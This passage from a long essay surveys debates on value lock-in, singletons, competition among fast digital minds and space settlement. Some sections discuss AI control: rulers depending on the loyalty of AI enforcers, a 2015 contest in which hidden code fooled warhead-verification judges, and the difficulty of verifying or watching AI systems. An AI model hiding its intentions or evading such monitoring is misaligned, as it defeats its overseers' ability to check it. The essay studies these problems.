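A world government could also come about by conquest, if one country's growth accelerated before the others'. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to 95. That seems generous, because Britain's rise multiplied the ratio of its output to everyone else's by about 17, and the same multiplication would take a country from 15 per cent to only about 75. Even 95 per cent might not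 be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons, and the artillery it could fire at Seoul, give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

Much faster growth would make a short lead more decisive. If two countries have economies of equal size and one gets a six-month head start on doubling its economy every month, its economy will be 64 times as large as its rival's when the rival begins.

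Conquering fast minds might then be easier than governing them. If a parliament of biological humans met every week, the minds would live through 19 subjective years between sittings. A type of mind that the parliament had banned might survive in secret as one mind in a million. If its numbers doubled relative to everyone else's every subjective decade, it would make up half the population after 73 calendar days. Human rulers would therefore have to leave day-to-day government to AI systems as fast as the minds being governed, and would depend entirely on those systems' loyalty.

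Agreements without a central ruler can work well on a small scale. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved one spot a day, so over a year everyone had a turn at each. The fishers watched each other and needed no outside police.

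If minds ran at 1,000 times human speed, human inspectors who came once a month would leave them 83 years of subjective time between visits, so the minds would have to watch each other or rely on equally fast inspectors. Punishment would also have to be quick. The political scientist Jon Hovi and his collaborators have proposed that countries signing environmental treaties deposit large sums in advance, which they would lose if they broke the rules. A mind that discounts the future by 1 per cent per subjective year would value such a loss at about a twenty-thousandth of its size if it came a calendar year later, but at 97 per cent if it came the next calendar day.

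Strong defences have protected unpopular or uncompetitive ways of life before. Some of the Andaman Islanders, in the Indian Ocean, kept hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Better ships ended this protection, though a few islanders still live that way. For every year that passed in a community of slow minds, faster rivals could spend 1,000 subjective years looking for a way in. The community's safety would therefore have to depend on physical limits, such as the distances between stars, rather than on its rivals' ignorance. A secure border also would not restrain competition among the minds inside it.

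### Changing what succeeds

Bostrom would avoid both of his bad outcomes, unconscious networks and endless drudgery, by changing which kinds of mind prosper. Banning the ruthlessly efficient kinds would be crude, because they would do much useful work. He prefers to tax them and subsidise minds that keep the valued traits. Owners would still use unconscious programs where they bring the largest gains.

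Suppose drudges own 20 per cent of all wealth and increase theirs by 10 per cent a month, while minds with friends and hobbies own the rest and increase theirs by 8 per cent. Without intervention, the drudges' share of wealth rises every month. If the government takes 1.6 per cent of their wealth each month and gives it to the others, both groups grow by 8.4 per cent and their shares stop changing. The drudges can still work as they please, and everyone gets some benefit from their efficiency.

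Private donations might not cover such a subsidy. A million people might want minds with friends and hobbies to exist in the distant future, but each would know that one contribution makes almost no difference. Each would spend the money on something else, so those minds could disappear.

Bostrom thinks a partial coalition would eventually fail because selection would then act on whole groups. In the example, the coalition's economy grows by 8.4 per cent a month. An equally large neighbour made up only of drudges would grow by 10 per cent a month and be twice as large as the coalition after about four years. The coalition would have to stop subsidising hobbies, accept a shrinking share of the total economy or restrain its neighbour. If it could reliably restrain every such neighbour, it would already be a singleton.

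Bostrom's remedy, a singleton, sounds more demanding than Assadi's three conditions largely because of its wording. In his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. A lasting alliance of all the great powers would qualify, as would a world government, so his remedy covers Assadi's first two conditions. He gives less attention to the third, a strong enough defence, which would let the coalition keep its subsidies while its neighbour grew.

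Minds with valued traits, such as hobbies, might also survive a war between many rival groups. Bostrom imagines that advanced minds could open themselves to inspection and commit permanently to an alliance. Each alliance would bargain for more members, and some minds with hobbies would end up on the winning side, with allies who could no longer abandon them. The winners would in effect be a singleton, so he thinks it would be better to create one directly and avoid the war.

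### Machines that enforce a bargain

Rivals may fail to make peace even when they agree about who would probably win a war. Suppose two states dispute 100 oilfields. Both think the stronger state has a 60 per cent chance of winning them all in a war, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10 fields by fighting. The weaker state can expect 30 fields from a war, so it would do better with a peaceful split of 60 to 40. But the extra oil would make the stronger state stronger still. If its chance of winning then rose to 75 per cent, the weaker state could expect only 15 fields from a later war, and might have to accept little more than that to avoid one. The weaker state foresees this, so it fights now, while it can still expect 30 fields.

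Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the stronger state cannot guarantee that it won't demand more later. AI systems built to obey a treaty could provide that guarantee. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that the two states design these systems together and give them enough military power to enforce the bargain. The weaker state could then count on keeping its 40 fields without trusting its rival's future leaders. These systems could also run as fast as the minds they policed, which would solve the problem of slow inspectors.

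Each state would have to be sure that the other had not hidden anything in the machines. Assadi cites a 2015 contest as a warning. Contestants wrote software for inspectors to check whether an object was a nuclear warhead, and tried to sneak malicious code in it past expert judges. Hidden code in the winning program changed how much of the measurement it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used this trick to get credit for dismantling weapons that it had secretly kept.

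Stricter programming languages might have blocked that trick. But if advanced AI systems resemble today's, their behaviour will depend on huge numbers of learned parameters that nobody can read like ordinary code. Assadi is therefore not persuaded by the common view among futurists that advanced AI systems will find it very easy to prove their intentions to each other. He accepts that better technology could make bargaining easier, for example by letting a country prove that it has a weapon without revealing where it is, but it could equally improve deception.

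An enforcer that works perfectly would also hold both states to the bargain if they later wanted to change it. The designers could let it accept any change that both governments approve. But it would then need to recognise which government was legitimate after a coup, or after the minds in charge had edited themselves, and the founders might never have agreed on what makes a government legitimate in those cases.

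### What control could cost

Bostrom concedes that a singleton could reduce some risks while raising the risk of an oppressive regime that is global and permanent. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks such a regime would also have a reason to stagnate. Officials can easily follow a rule against all change, but a rule against dangerous changes requires them to judge which ones are dangerous. With no competitors, the regime could stagnate without being overtaken. Hanson's worry that institutions rot also applies, since a world government would have no rival to replace it.

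Carlsmith compares a government that suppresses new kinds of mind to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Such a government might behave like a guild that keeps out newcomers, and so lose whatever they would have discovered. If it imposed one culture everywhere, nobody would be living differently to show it its mistakes. He adds that selection happens at many levels, so a government could stop minds from competing for resources while its own departments still competed for influence, with the most ambitious ones winning.

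*AGI and Lock-in* points out that a loyal AI system may not understand what a much more capable one is doing, so a dominant government that needs to watch everyone might have to prohibit any AI superior to its own. At 2022 prices, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so a full-time AI watcher for each person would have cost about $88,000 a year. That price should fall a great deal, and a rich society could afford it for biological people, but fast digital minds would be harder to watch. If each needed a watcher of similar speed and ability, surveillance would use about as much computing power as the rest of society. Spot checks would use less computing power but would miss more.

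People who argue for control also tend to picture the version they would like best. Suppose, for illustration, that the intended order is worth 100, unrestrained competition 30 and a permanent tyranny minus 50. If an attempt at control can end only in the intended order or in tyranny, it is worth making only if the intended order has more than about a 53 per cent chance. If failure would instead bring a dull but harmless stagnation worth 10, the chance need only be above about 22 per cent. The case for control therefore depends as much on how bad a failed attempt would be as on how bad competition would be.

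Restraining competition also raises the question of who has the right to decide. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical post about MacAskill's 2022 book, objects that he and his movement claim to act as humanity's legislators without anyone's authority or consent. Any plan to steer the long-run future faces some form of this objection, though leaving the outcome to competition does not get everyone's consent either. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed would have a particular grievance, because five years after humans wrote the rules, the rules would be 5,000 subjective years old to them, and most of these minds might not have existed when the rules were written.

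### Whether protecting reflection would end it

MacAskill's own proposal, meant to leave the decision open, is a "long reflection", a secure period in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible, such as fixing its values or spreading to other stars. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one firm from taking over a market.

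This leads to what he calls the lock-in paradox, that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. If nothing were locked in, the societies with the strongest armies could suppress the rest, and their values would become permanent. A society that wants to keep its options open may therefore first have to entrench some protections, such as free speech and limits on conquest, so that those who would gain by removing them cannot.

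In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that any power strong enough to hold back competitors worldwide for centuries would be strong enough to impose its own values. He accepts that competition may eventually make values converge too, but guesses that this would take much longer than under a central power that regulates competition. He suspects that many people favour such regulation because they are sure they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. Hanson grants that MacAskill is less sure of this than most, but MacAskill does not consider the danger that his own safeguards could cause lock-in.

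MacAskill's own view of moral argument makes this charge harder to answer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that moral progress is not generally a random walk because good arguments have some influence on what people believe, though he called this influence a "weak force". Even a weak force can eventually outweigh random drift if it always pushes the same way. But fashion, self-interest and competition may push steadily too. For good arguments to prevail, somebody would have to restrain those other forces, and the weaker the influence of argument, the more control this would take.

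Differences in speed add a practical problem. If humans reflected for 500 years while digital minds ran 1,000 times as fast, those minds would live through 500,000 subjective years before the humans reached a conclusion. The digital minds would have to either stop or take part. If they did all the reflecting, 500 subjective years would take six calendar months, and biological people would have little time to follow the discussion.

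One reply to Hanson is to fix how decisions are made and leave open what people decide. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that resists all changes except a few kinds that people endorse, such as those made through voting or moral reflection. This would be safer than fixing a full set of values, but procedures contain values too. Under a rule of one mind, one vote, a mind that copied itself, and whose copies did the same, would outnumber a million other citizens after twenty doublings. A rule against counting copies would prevent this, but it would also deny a vote to minds that may have lived separately for centuries. Whoever writes the voting rules would therefore have to answer some of the questions that were supposed to be left to reflection.

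Hanson guesses at the timing without modelling it, and he doubts that any one group could quickly take over the world in the first place. But his warning applies even to guardians with good intentions. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that once a society has set up central enforcement and regular vetting of its AI systems, making the arrangement last many times longer might take few extra resources. Temporary guardians would therefore need few extra resources to make their power permanent just when they were supposed to give it up. They could bind their enforcers to disband on a set date, but those enforcers would need to be as loyal and resistant to tampering as enforcers meant to last for ever.

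### Narrow bans and general control

A government might avoid much of this danger by banning only a few values. A listener at one of Carlsmith's talks suggested allowing every kind of mind except those that want growth for its own sake. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be much easier if only those minds were dangerous, but he thought people would still have to consider other ways good values might lose. The ban would also have no clear boundary, because competition rewards each small step towards valuing power for its own sake.

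Bostrom sees bans on dangerous minds as a useful addition to taxes and subsidies when the harm is clear and preventing it is cheap and ethical. He does not think bans would be enough on their own, partly because harmless minds can become dangerous as they learn.

Even a ban limited to power-maximisers could require inspecting a very large number of minds. Suppose that 1,000 of a billion new minds are power-maximisers, and that a test catches 99 per cent of power-maximisers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other minds. The test would catch 990 power-maximisers and miss ten. It would also flag about a million harmless minds, which would make up more than 99.9 per cent of all those flagged. Officials would have to decide what to do with the flagged minds, and the ten power-maximisers that were missed could still multiply.

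Restrictions on conduct do not require anyone to read a mind's motives, though they have gaps of their own.

| Measure | What enforcers need to see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on minds that value growth for its own sake | The motives of every new mind, with later checks | Minds can hide the motive or acquire it gradually |
| Ban on particular acts, such as building weapons of mass destruction | Factories, laboratories and computer networks | A ruthless mind can still outgrow others legally |
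| Taxes on ruthless efficiency and subsidies for valued traits | Wealth, and how each mind works | Owners can disguise one type as the other |
| General control of copying, research and travel | Nearly everything | One bad decision affects everyone |

A sensible government would probably start by restricting dangerous acts, which are easier to define and which almost everyone has a reason to prevent. It could add taxes if valued traits began to disappear, and inspect motives only where a single mind could do great harm. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be fairly minimal in this way, allowing experiments and stepping in later if one went wrong. That would work only if it noticed while the mistake could still be corrected, and a ship that has left for another star may be impossible to catch. He therefore suggests that a singleton could postpone large-scale space settlement until it could ensure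 that its settlers, and everything they built, would keep wanting to obey its basic laws.

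## How settling space would separate and preserve differences

Settlers around another star would be hard to talk to as well as hard to catch. Minds at Alpha Centauri running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 8,700 subjective years for a reply from Earth. They could not share a culture with the people they had left, and no government could rule both places by discussion.

Suppose the settlers tried to keep up with home by adopting the values they heard were current there. The news would be 4,350 subjective years old when it arrived. In the random-walk model, opinion at home would typically be 66 steps away from the reported values by then, about twice as far as a society drifts in 1,000 years. For settlers 100,000 light years away, roughly the width of the galaxy, the gap would be about 10,000 steps.

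A shared anchor keeps settlements' values similar much better than messages do. If something pulls each settlement's values 1 per cent of the way back towards the same stored original each year, any two settlements typically stay within about ten steps of each other, even in different galaxies. Settlers who want to remain one civilisation therefore have to take its fixed values with them when they leave. A guest on a show by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours similarly argued that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so they might want to work out beforehand what should be true for all their descendants.

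Distance also changes selection. A type of mind that takes over one star system cannot replace the minds in the next without crossing the space between them. This protects differences between systems, though not within them. But at the edge of settled space, empty stars may go to whoever arrives first, so distance adds selection for speed there.

### The race to the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled how this selection might work. His colonists travel in "seeds", which land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources and launch more seeds. The colonists choose where to land, how long to stay, how fast and how far the new seeds fly, and how tough to make them. Many seeds never arrive, because at such speeds a grain of dust can destroy them. At the frontier, where every oasis is free, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

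*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the resources available for seeds at launch, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds launched for each one that survives.

Suppose a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every year. One seed in 1,000 survives, and each flight covers ten light years at half the speed of light. A patient colony that waits 20 years can launch about a million seeds and found about 1,000 colonies. A hasty colony that launches after ten years can send about 1,000 seeds and found one colony. But the hasty colonists advance ten light years every 30 years, including the wait before launch, while the patient ones take 40. After 1,200 years the hasty colonists are 400 light years out and the patient ones are 300.

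Hanson shows that colonists at a stable frontier always end up leaving as early as they can without dying out, with an average of one surviving seed per colony. If some colonies could produce more survivors than that, a few of them could use the surplus resources to go faster, and their descendants would pull ahead. The frontier is eventually held by colonists who use all their resources to stay in front, whatever the first colonists wanted.

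Colonists who fall behind still have the same preferences as those at the frontier, so they hurry after them instead of building anything to last. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched, because the colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth. They ignore most starlight, which takes too long to collect, and they miss a few oases. A region they had passed through might therefore look empty, and Hanson points out that our own solar system could be one of the places they missed.

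### What could slow the race

The model assumes that colonists' values vary, that each colony can act on its own values, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to work. It also assumes that technology has stopped changing, that nobody enforces claims to empty oases, and that whoever lands first keeps the oasis without spending resources to defend it.

Hanson thought the model's most serious omission might be slower colonists with different preferences. A second wave moving at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would have covered less than half the volume at any given time. But the first wave would have left most of the starlight unused, so slower colonists who wanted to live beside one star for a billion years might do well.

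The race also becomes less wasteful if ships soon approach the speed of light. Raising a ship's speed from 50 to 80 per cent of light speed takes about four times the launch energy and makes it 60 per cent faster. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes three and a half times the energy and makes it less than 1 per cent faster. That small gain could still decide who gets an empty galaxy, because over a billion light years the faster ship would arrive about nine million years earlier. The speed limit therefore leaves a reason to race, but it may let everyone reach nearly the same top speed without using up most of their resources.

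If settlers divided up the stars in advance and could enforce the division, arriving first would gain them nothing. Hanson doubted that anyone could enforce such claims against ships moving at a large fraction of light speed. A ship that set off from ten light years away at 99 per cent of light speed would arrive only 37 days after the light from its launch, though guards running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those days as about a century. Hanson (2008) later wrote that whether reckless or restrained settlers predominate depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He noted that creatures in nature coordinate within a tribe but hardly at all on larger scales.

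### Reaching every galaxy from one star

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how settlers might avoid short hops by launching probes directly at other galaxies. In this plan, machines take Mercury apart over 31 years and turn about half of it into solar collectors around the Sun, which power the launchers. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself and a rocket for slowing down at the end. On arrival, the machine builds a new base and sends copies of itself to the surrounding stars.

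| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Sun's full output needed, 30-gram machines | Sun's full output needed, 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 per cent | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80 per cent | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99 per cent | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

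The six hours in the title is the figure for the fusion rocket and assumes the 30-gram machine. Nobody has built anything like it, though an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. The 500-tonne machine comes from a much more cautious 1980 design. Even that version would need only a few thousand years of sunlight, a small fraction of the billions of years a star shines.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the plan. They allow 40 of the fastest probes for each galaxy, so that at least one should get through. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust, and by their formula ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion probes for each of the farthest galaxies. The need to slow down on arrival also limits a probe's speed. A fusion probe weighs about 14 tonnes at launch if it has to slow down from 80 per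 cent of light speed, but over a billion tonnes if it has to slow down from 99 per cent.

This plan leaves selection much less time to work than Hanson's does. At the extreme, only two steps separate the original civilisation from any of its colonies, one to a galaxy and one to a star within it. Crossing our galaxy ten light years at a time would take about 10,000 steps. If a type of colonist gained 1 per cent on the others at each step, it could grow from one in a trillion to half the population in about 2,800 steps, but over two steps it would gain only 2 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that there would be no tendency to waste resources and that the founders could control the whole project more easily.

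Long flights would also preserve old values. A probe switched off for a billion years has no experiences, so its values could change only through damage, which error correction can repair. The settlers farthest from home might therefore start out with the values held at launch, long after people at home had abandoned them.

Even short chains of colonies do not guarantee stability, because every colony can still change after it lands. *Space races*, a follow-up paper, notes that the original plan was not designed for maximum speed and that competition among the settlers might lead them to act differently. Founders might also prefer a plan that uses less energy but has more steps. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that aiming for clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

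If launching probes took few resources, a government would also find it hard to keep everyone under the same rules. A religious group, or criminals on the run, might need only a few probes to escape. If they left at 80 per cent of light speed and the police followed a year later at 99 per cent, the police would catch them after about four light years, provided they knew which way to go. If both travelled at 99 per cent, the police would never catch them in flight. Because the universe is expanding, some fugitives could reach places that no later pursuer could. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a government determined to prevent this would have to send "police probes" to most of the reachable universe first, even if it had no other use for the space.

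### Whether settled stars could be defended

Territory is defence-dominant if holding it takes far fewer resources than capturing it. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that if star systems are defence-dominant, lock-in could happen without anyone planning it. The first owners would only have to live for ever or leave their stars to their heirs.

Much would then depend on how the stars were allocated. Under a rule of finders keepers, they would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began. An auction would favour whoever was richest when it was held. If a six-month head start had made one country's economy 64 times as large as its rival's, the rival might get only about 1.5 per cent of the stars. If both waited until growth had levelled off and they were equally rich, the rival could buy half. MacAskill warns that even a principled procedure could permanently lock in a bad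 outcome if the principle was wrong. Later trade and gifts could change who owned what, but people could trade or give away only what they had received.

Carlsmith is struck by how confidently people tell him that war in space favours the defender. He doesn't claim to know that it favours the attacker, but if it does, peaceful civilisations could not opt out of an arms race with power-maximisers. On Earth, defensive advantages have not lasted. For example, castles protected their owners only until attackers had good cannon.

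In Patel's interview, Shulman said that distance helps the defender, because sending weapons to another star at close to light speed takes an enormous amount of energy and dust can destroy them on the way, while the defender can use everything already there. But he also said that a star releases its energy over billions of years, so capturing one could be worthwhile even if the attack were very inefficient. If the attack used a thousand years of a star's output and the winner then held the captured star for a billion years, the winner would gain a million times as much energy as the attack used.

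The defender could reduce that gain by using up the star first. Shulman imagines turning stars into black holes and extracting most of their usable energy quickly, so the attacker would face better-armed defenders and win very little. This would require a way to release the energy much faster than a star does. He did not claim to know which side would have the advantage over millions of years.

Even a large defensive advantage may not protect a small civilisation from a very large one. Suppose only 1 per cent of the energy an attacker spends reaches the target as usable force. If both sides save their energy for a century, a defender with one star can hold off an attacker with 50, but an attacker with 1,000 could deliver ten times as much energy as the defender had saved. Equal neighbours might therefore live in peace for a very long time, but a power that had gained several hundred stars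 could take the rest one by one. Alliances could prevent this if help arrived in time, which is difficult when allies are years apart even at light speed.

If defence is strong enough at every scale, selection between star systems largely ends once every system has an owner. Early values could then persist, whether or not they would have won a longer competition. A cruel regime would be as safe as a kind one, and outsiders could not rescue its subjects. If large attackers usually win, the first allocation gives some groups a head start but does not decide the outcome. Competition would continue as long as there were stars worth taking, and would favour those most willing to devote resources to weapons.

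Separation might also make war more likely, since settlements that have grown apart and share no government have little reason to trust each other. Drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, Phil Torres argued in Nautilus that settling the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Distrust between settlements would pose little danger if defence is strong, but if attack is strong, each would have a reason to strike before the others did.

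### Contact with other civilisations

A government that controlled everyone descended from humans could still encounter an alien civilisation. Such an encounter is the main outside limit on lock-in, and how soon it might happen depends on how common expanding civilisations are.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) give the best-known estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They assume that life like ours has to pass several hard steps, each of which usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* such steps, a planet's chance of passing them all grows with the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, a planet habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. Since some small stars will last for trillions of years, most advanced life should appear much later than we did. This conclusion fails only if there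 are very few hard steps and long-lived planets are mostly unsuitable for life.

Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by supposing that some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, civilisations like ours have to arise early, before all the space is taken. From this model, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They think we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

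We might not have seen any expanding civilisations yet because they would travel almost as fast as the light that reveals them. If a civilisation a billion light years away expanded towards us at 99 per cent of light speed, we would see it coming only about ten million years before it arrived, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At half the speed of light, we would have a billion years' notice.

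Even if civilisations met in 200 million years, minds running at 1,000 times human speed would first have 200 billion subjective years without alien interference. What happened afterwards would again depend on the balance between attack and defence. In the model, civilisations stop expanding where they meet, so it cannot show whether such borders would last. If they did, contact would limit how far a civilisation's values could spread but would not overturn them. Otherwise, a civilisation that had restrained competition at home might meet one selected for conquest. Carlsmith accepts that the restrained civilisation would probably lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race.

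He doubts that the meeting will happen, though. He thinks the most natural explanation for why we see no aliens is that life is extremely rare and the universe is extremely large, and he finds the reasoning behind the grabby model too elaborate to outweigh this. MacAskill is less sure, and gives a chance of around 50 per cent that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if no civilisation from Earth did.

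We see no sign of alien civilisations, which gives some support to Carlsmith's view. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed could have reached us by now from 388 million galaxies. If one galaxy in 100 million had launched such probes in every direction at that time, we would expect about four sets to have arrived. But if an earlier arrival would have stopped humans from evolving, we could only find ourselves in a place that nobody had settled, however common such probes were.

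Visitors might also be hard to notice. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the absence of visible galaxy-wide engineering does not rule out machines that expand quietly. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing so openly. If they are right, the lack of visible engineering does not show that the nearest rival is a billion years away.

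If the meeting does come, the settlers at the frontier will face it first. Under a plan like the one in *Eternity in six hours*, they might have started with values and instructions that someone chose a billion years earlier, in the few hours before launch, and they could not get new ones from home in time.

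## Which changes of value would be a loss

Founders who choose values for settlers a billion years ahead have to decide which changes to prevent, because fixing every value would also preserve the founders' mistakes, and fixing none would leave later values to drift and competition.

Suppose the woman of forty-five finds the digital minds' society flourishing after its 5,000 subjective years. Its members are rich, they have not fought a war for millennia, and their science is far ahead of ours. But they no longer care about consciousness, friendship or the welfare of the weak. When they build a mind, they choose between conscious and unconscious designs by price. They keep their contracts but have no friends, and if a mind cannot pay for its computer time, they switch it off. They still respect the woman's property, so she is safe for now.

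Some of this might be a smaller change than it looks. In the debates Lantz paraphrases, Grace says she would not mind enjoying different foods, but would not want to lose the underlying value of having food she enjoys. Similarly, if these minds shared memories and felt close to everyone they shared them with, they might have exchanged one form of closeness for another. The harder case, considered here, is that nothing has replaced friendship.

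### Why losing one value might ruin the rest

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the minds that shape it inherit human morality in detail. He would welcome an unfamiliar future, even a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and projects he could not understand. But he thinks valuable things appear only because someone who values them acts to create them, so even that future depends on the human desire for such a future.

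He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind that never got bored might find its favourite experience and replay it for ever. A mind that wanted good feelings, but did not care whether they were about anything real, might feel that it had helped a friend when no friend existed. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed. (Yudkowsky is not sure that this last mind is possible.)

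How much one loss matters depends on how values combine. Suppose we score the society from 0 to 1 on ten things people value, and it gets full marks on seven but zero on consciousness, friendship and care for the weak. Its worth is 0.7 if we average the scores but zero if we multiply them, and even 0.1 on each of the three would raise the product to only 0.001. Yudkowsky's view is closer to multiplication, although he thinks only some losses would destroy everything. According to his *In Praise of Boredom*, losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value. The society has lost its sympathy and no longer protects consciousness.

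One reply is that useful traits will come back by themselves. On this view, a mind that never got bored would miss opportunities, so successful minds should all love novelty. Yudkowsky answers that a mind needs to explore only while exploring is useful. A mind with a million days and a thousand activities to choose from could try each activity for a day, then repeat the best one for the remaining 999,000 days.

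He thinks some changes of value are improvements. People often give up an old rule because it conflicts with a higher standard, as when someone abandons a custom on learning that it hurts people. But he thinks that any improvement requires such a standard, and that ours exists only in human brains. If it disappeared, nobody would be left who wanted it back. The society may still contain plenty of happy, conscious minds, if those happen to take the fewest resources to run, but nobody there would object if such minds disappeared.

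### Descendants as strange as we are to our ancestors

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) discusses a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI system will want once it becomes powerful. He objects that the same reasoning would apply to any descendants changed by training or natural selection, including biological ones, so we would have to fear them all. He doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, or that a mind's training tells us nothing about what it will want later. He also sees no reason to mind change that is fast by the calendar if it is slow for the minds who live through it.

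*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* argues that our descendants would have become strange to us even without AI. Cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and the paper forecasts that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, a century would bring as much change as 5,000 years at the current rate. The paper also argues that if people had known what was coming, they would probably have voted against most of the changes we now call progress.

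His essay for Quillette, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), gives a more positive reason to accept such descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes our behaviour and that of our descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least 10,000 years. He considers AI systems our descendants because developers are passing on laughter, friendship, law and inquiry to them. He argues that natural selection favours creatures that side with their descendants, however different those descendants are.

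This gives the woman little reason to welcome the society. People do not have to want what natural selection favours, and those who use contraception have already chosen otherwise. If friendship is one of the "genes" that make AI systems our descendants, a society without friendship has also lost part of what made it ours. It still has law and inquiry, but its kinship with us weakens as its values change.

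In Carlsmith's reconstruction, Hanson argues that it is prejudiced to fear future AI systems more than future humans. People do so because they expect AI systems to kill or rob them, or to fill the future with worthless things, but Hanson thinks future humans are about as likely to do these things. He expects AI systems to resemble us because developers will design them for human roles, and he expects the law to restrain them. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because a system can do a human job without having human values, and laws may not restrain those who have most of the power.

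Carlsmith takes more seriously the claim that human values would change a great deal anyway. But if future humans would want things that we would find worthless even after full reflection, he thinks anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to exert more control over it. He also thinks that, in that case, strange human descendants would be no argument for accepting equally strange AI systems. He is uneasy about controlling what future people value, and thinks Hanson is right to point out this discomfort.

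Carlsmith argues that it shows little that most of us are glad the ancient Greeks did not make us more Greek, because nearly everyone is glad to have been created with their own values, and this would be just as true of minds that wanted to create as much suffering as possible. He asks instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they could think it over. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery, but if good arguments would have changed his mind, preserving it for ever would have been a mistake by his own standards. Likewise, the woman can learn very little from the society's satisfaction with its values, and she should ask what its founders would think after hearing the whole story.

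### Protecting the deliberation instead of its result

Christiano would object to how the society changed, because biological people had no time to take part. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), he proposes separating social change from technological change. Developers might build very capable AI systems within years, but people would want many generations to decide what kind of minds should succeed them. He therefore wants AI systems that can run companies, or even fight wars, on people's behalf without forcing that decision. He thinks nobody should yet build a technology if people could cope with it only by handing the world over to it.

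Christiano doubts that even a hundred years would be long enough. He trusts a process in which people argue, raise children and try to make each generation a little better than the last. In the meantime, governments would restrict particular dangers, such as private tank factories or AI advice on how to kill a million people. He thinks such rules could work for a very long time, though not for ever. He also does not want an AI company to decide when humanity is ready. When he said this, he was serving on a trust that helps choose the board of Anthropic, an AI company.

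The long reflection is a more ambitious version of the same idea. Ord suggested that it should last "centuries (or more)", and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. The Global Priorities Institute proposed perhaps tens of thousands of years, in a description quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. Hanson opposed the idea in a 2021 post, *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. A long reflection is one possible form of "viatopia", MacAskill's broader aim in Forethought's *Better Futures*. Viatopia is a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. Many moral views could flourish there, and people would make major decisions only after careful thought.

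People who deliberate for that long would also drift. Suppose, as before, that each commitment has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each 25-year generation. After 300 years of reflection, people would still have about 99 per cent of their original commitments. After 10,000 years they would have 67 per cent, and after a million years almost none. They could become as indifferent to the weak as the fast society, though it would take them much longer.

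Deliberating slowly might also be unfair to the AI systems that do the work in the meantime. Christiano thinks it quite possible that people will eventually build systems that it would be seriously wrong to mistreat, and he says nobody has a good idea of when that will happen. If it does, he thinks companies should not build them in large numbers as tools to make money. His plan therefore works best if the systems cannot be wronged.

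Suppose the society became indifferent to the weak through 5,000 subjective years of patient debate, open to every mind that wanted to join. Someone who cares only about the process would also have to accept that indifference. Most people would conclude that the debate had gone wrong somewhere, which suggests that they want to protect at least some values as well as the process.

### Whether reflection would bring minds together

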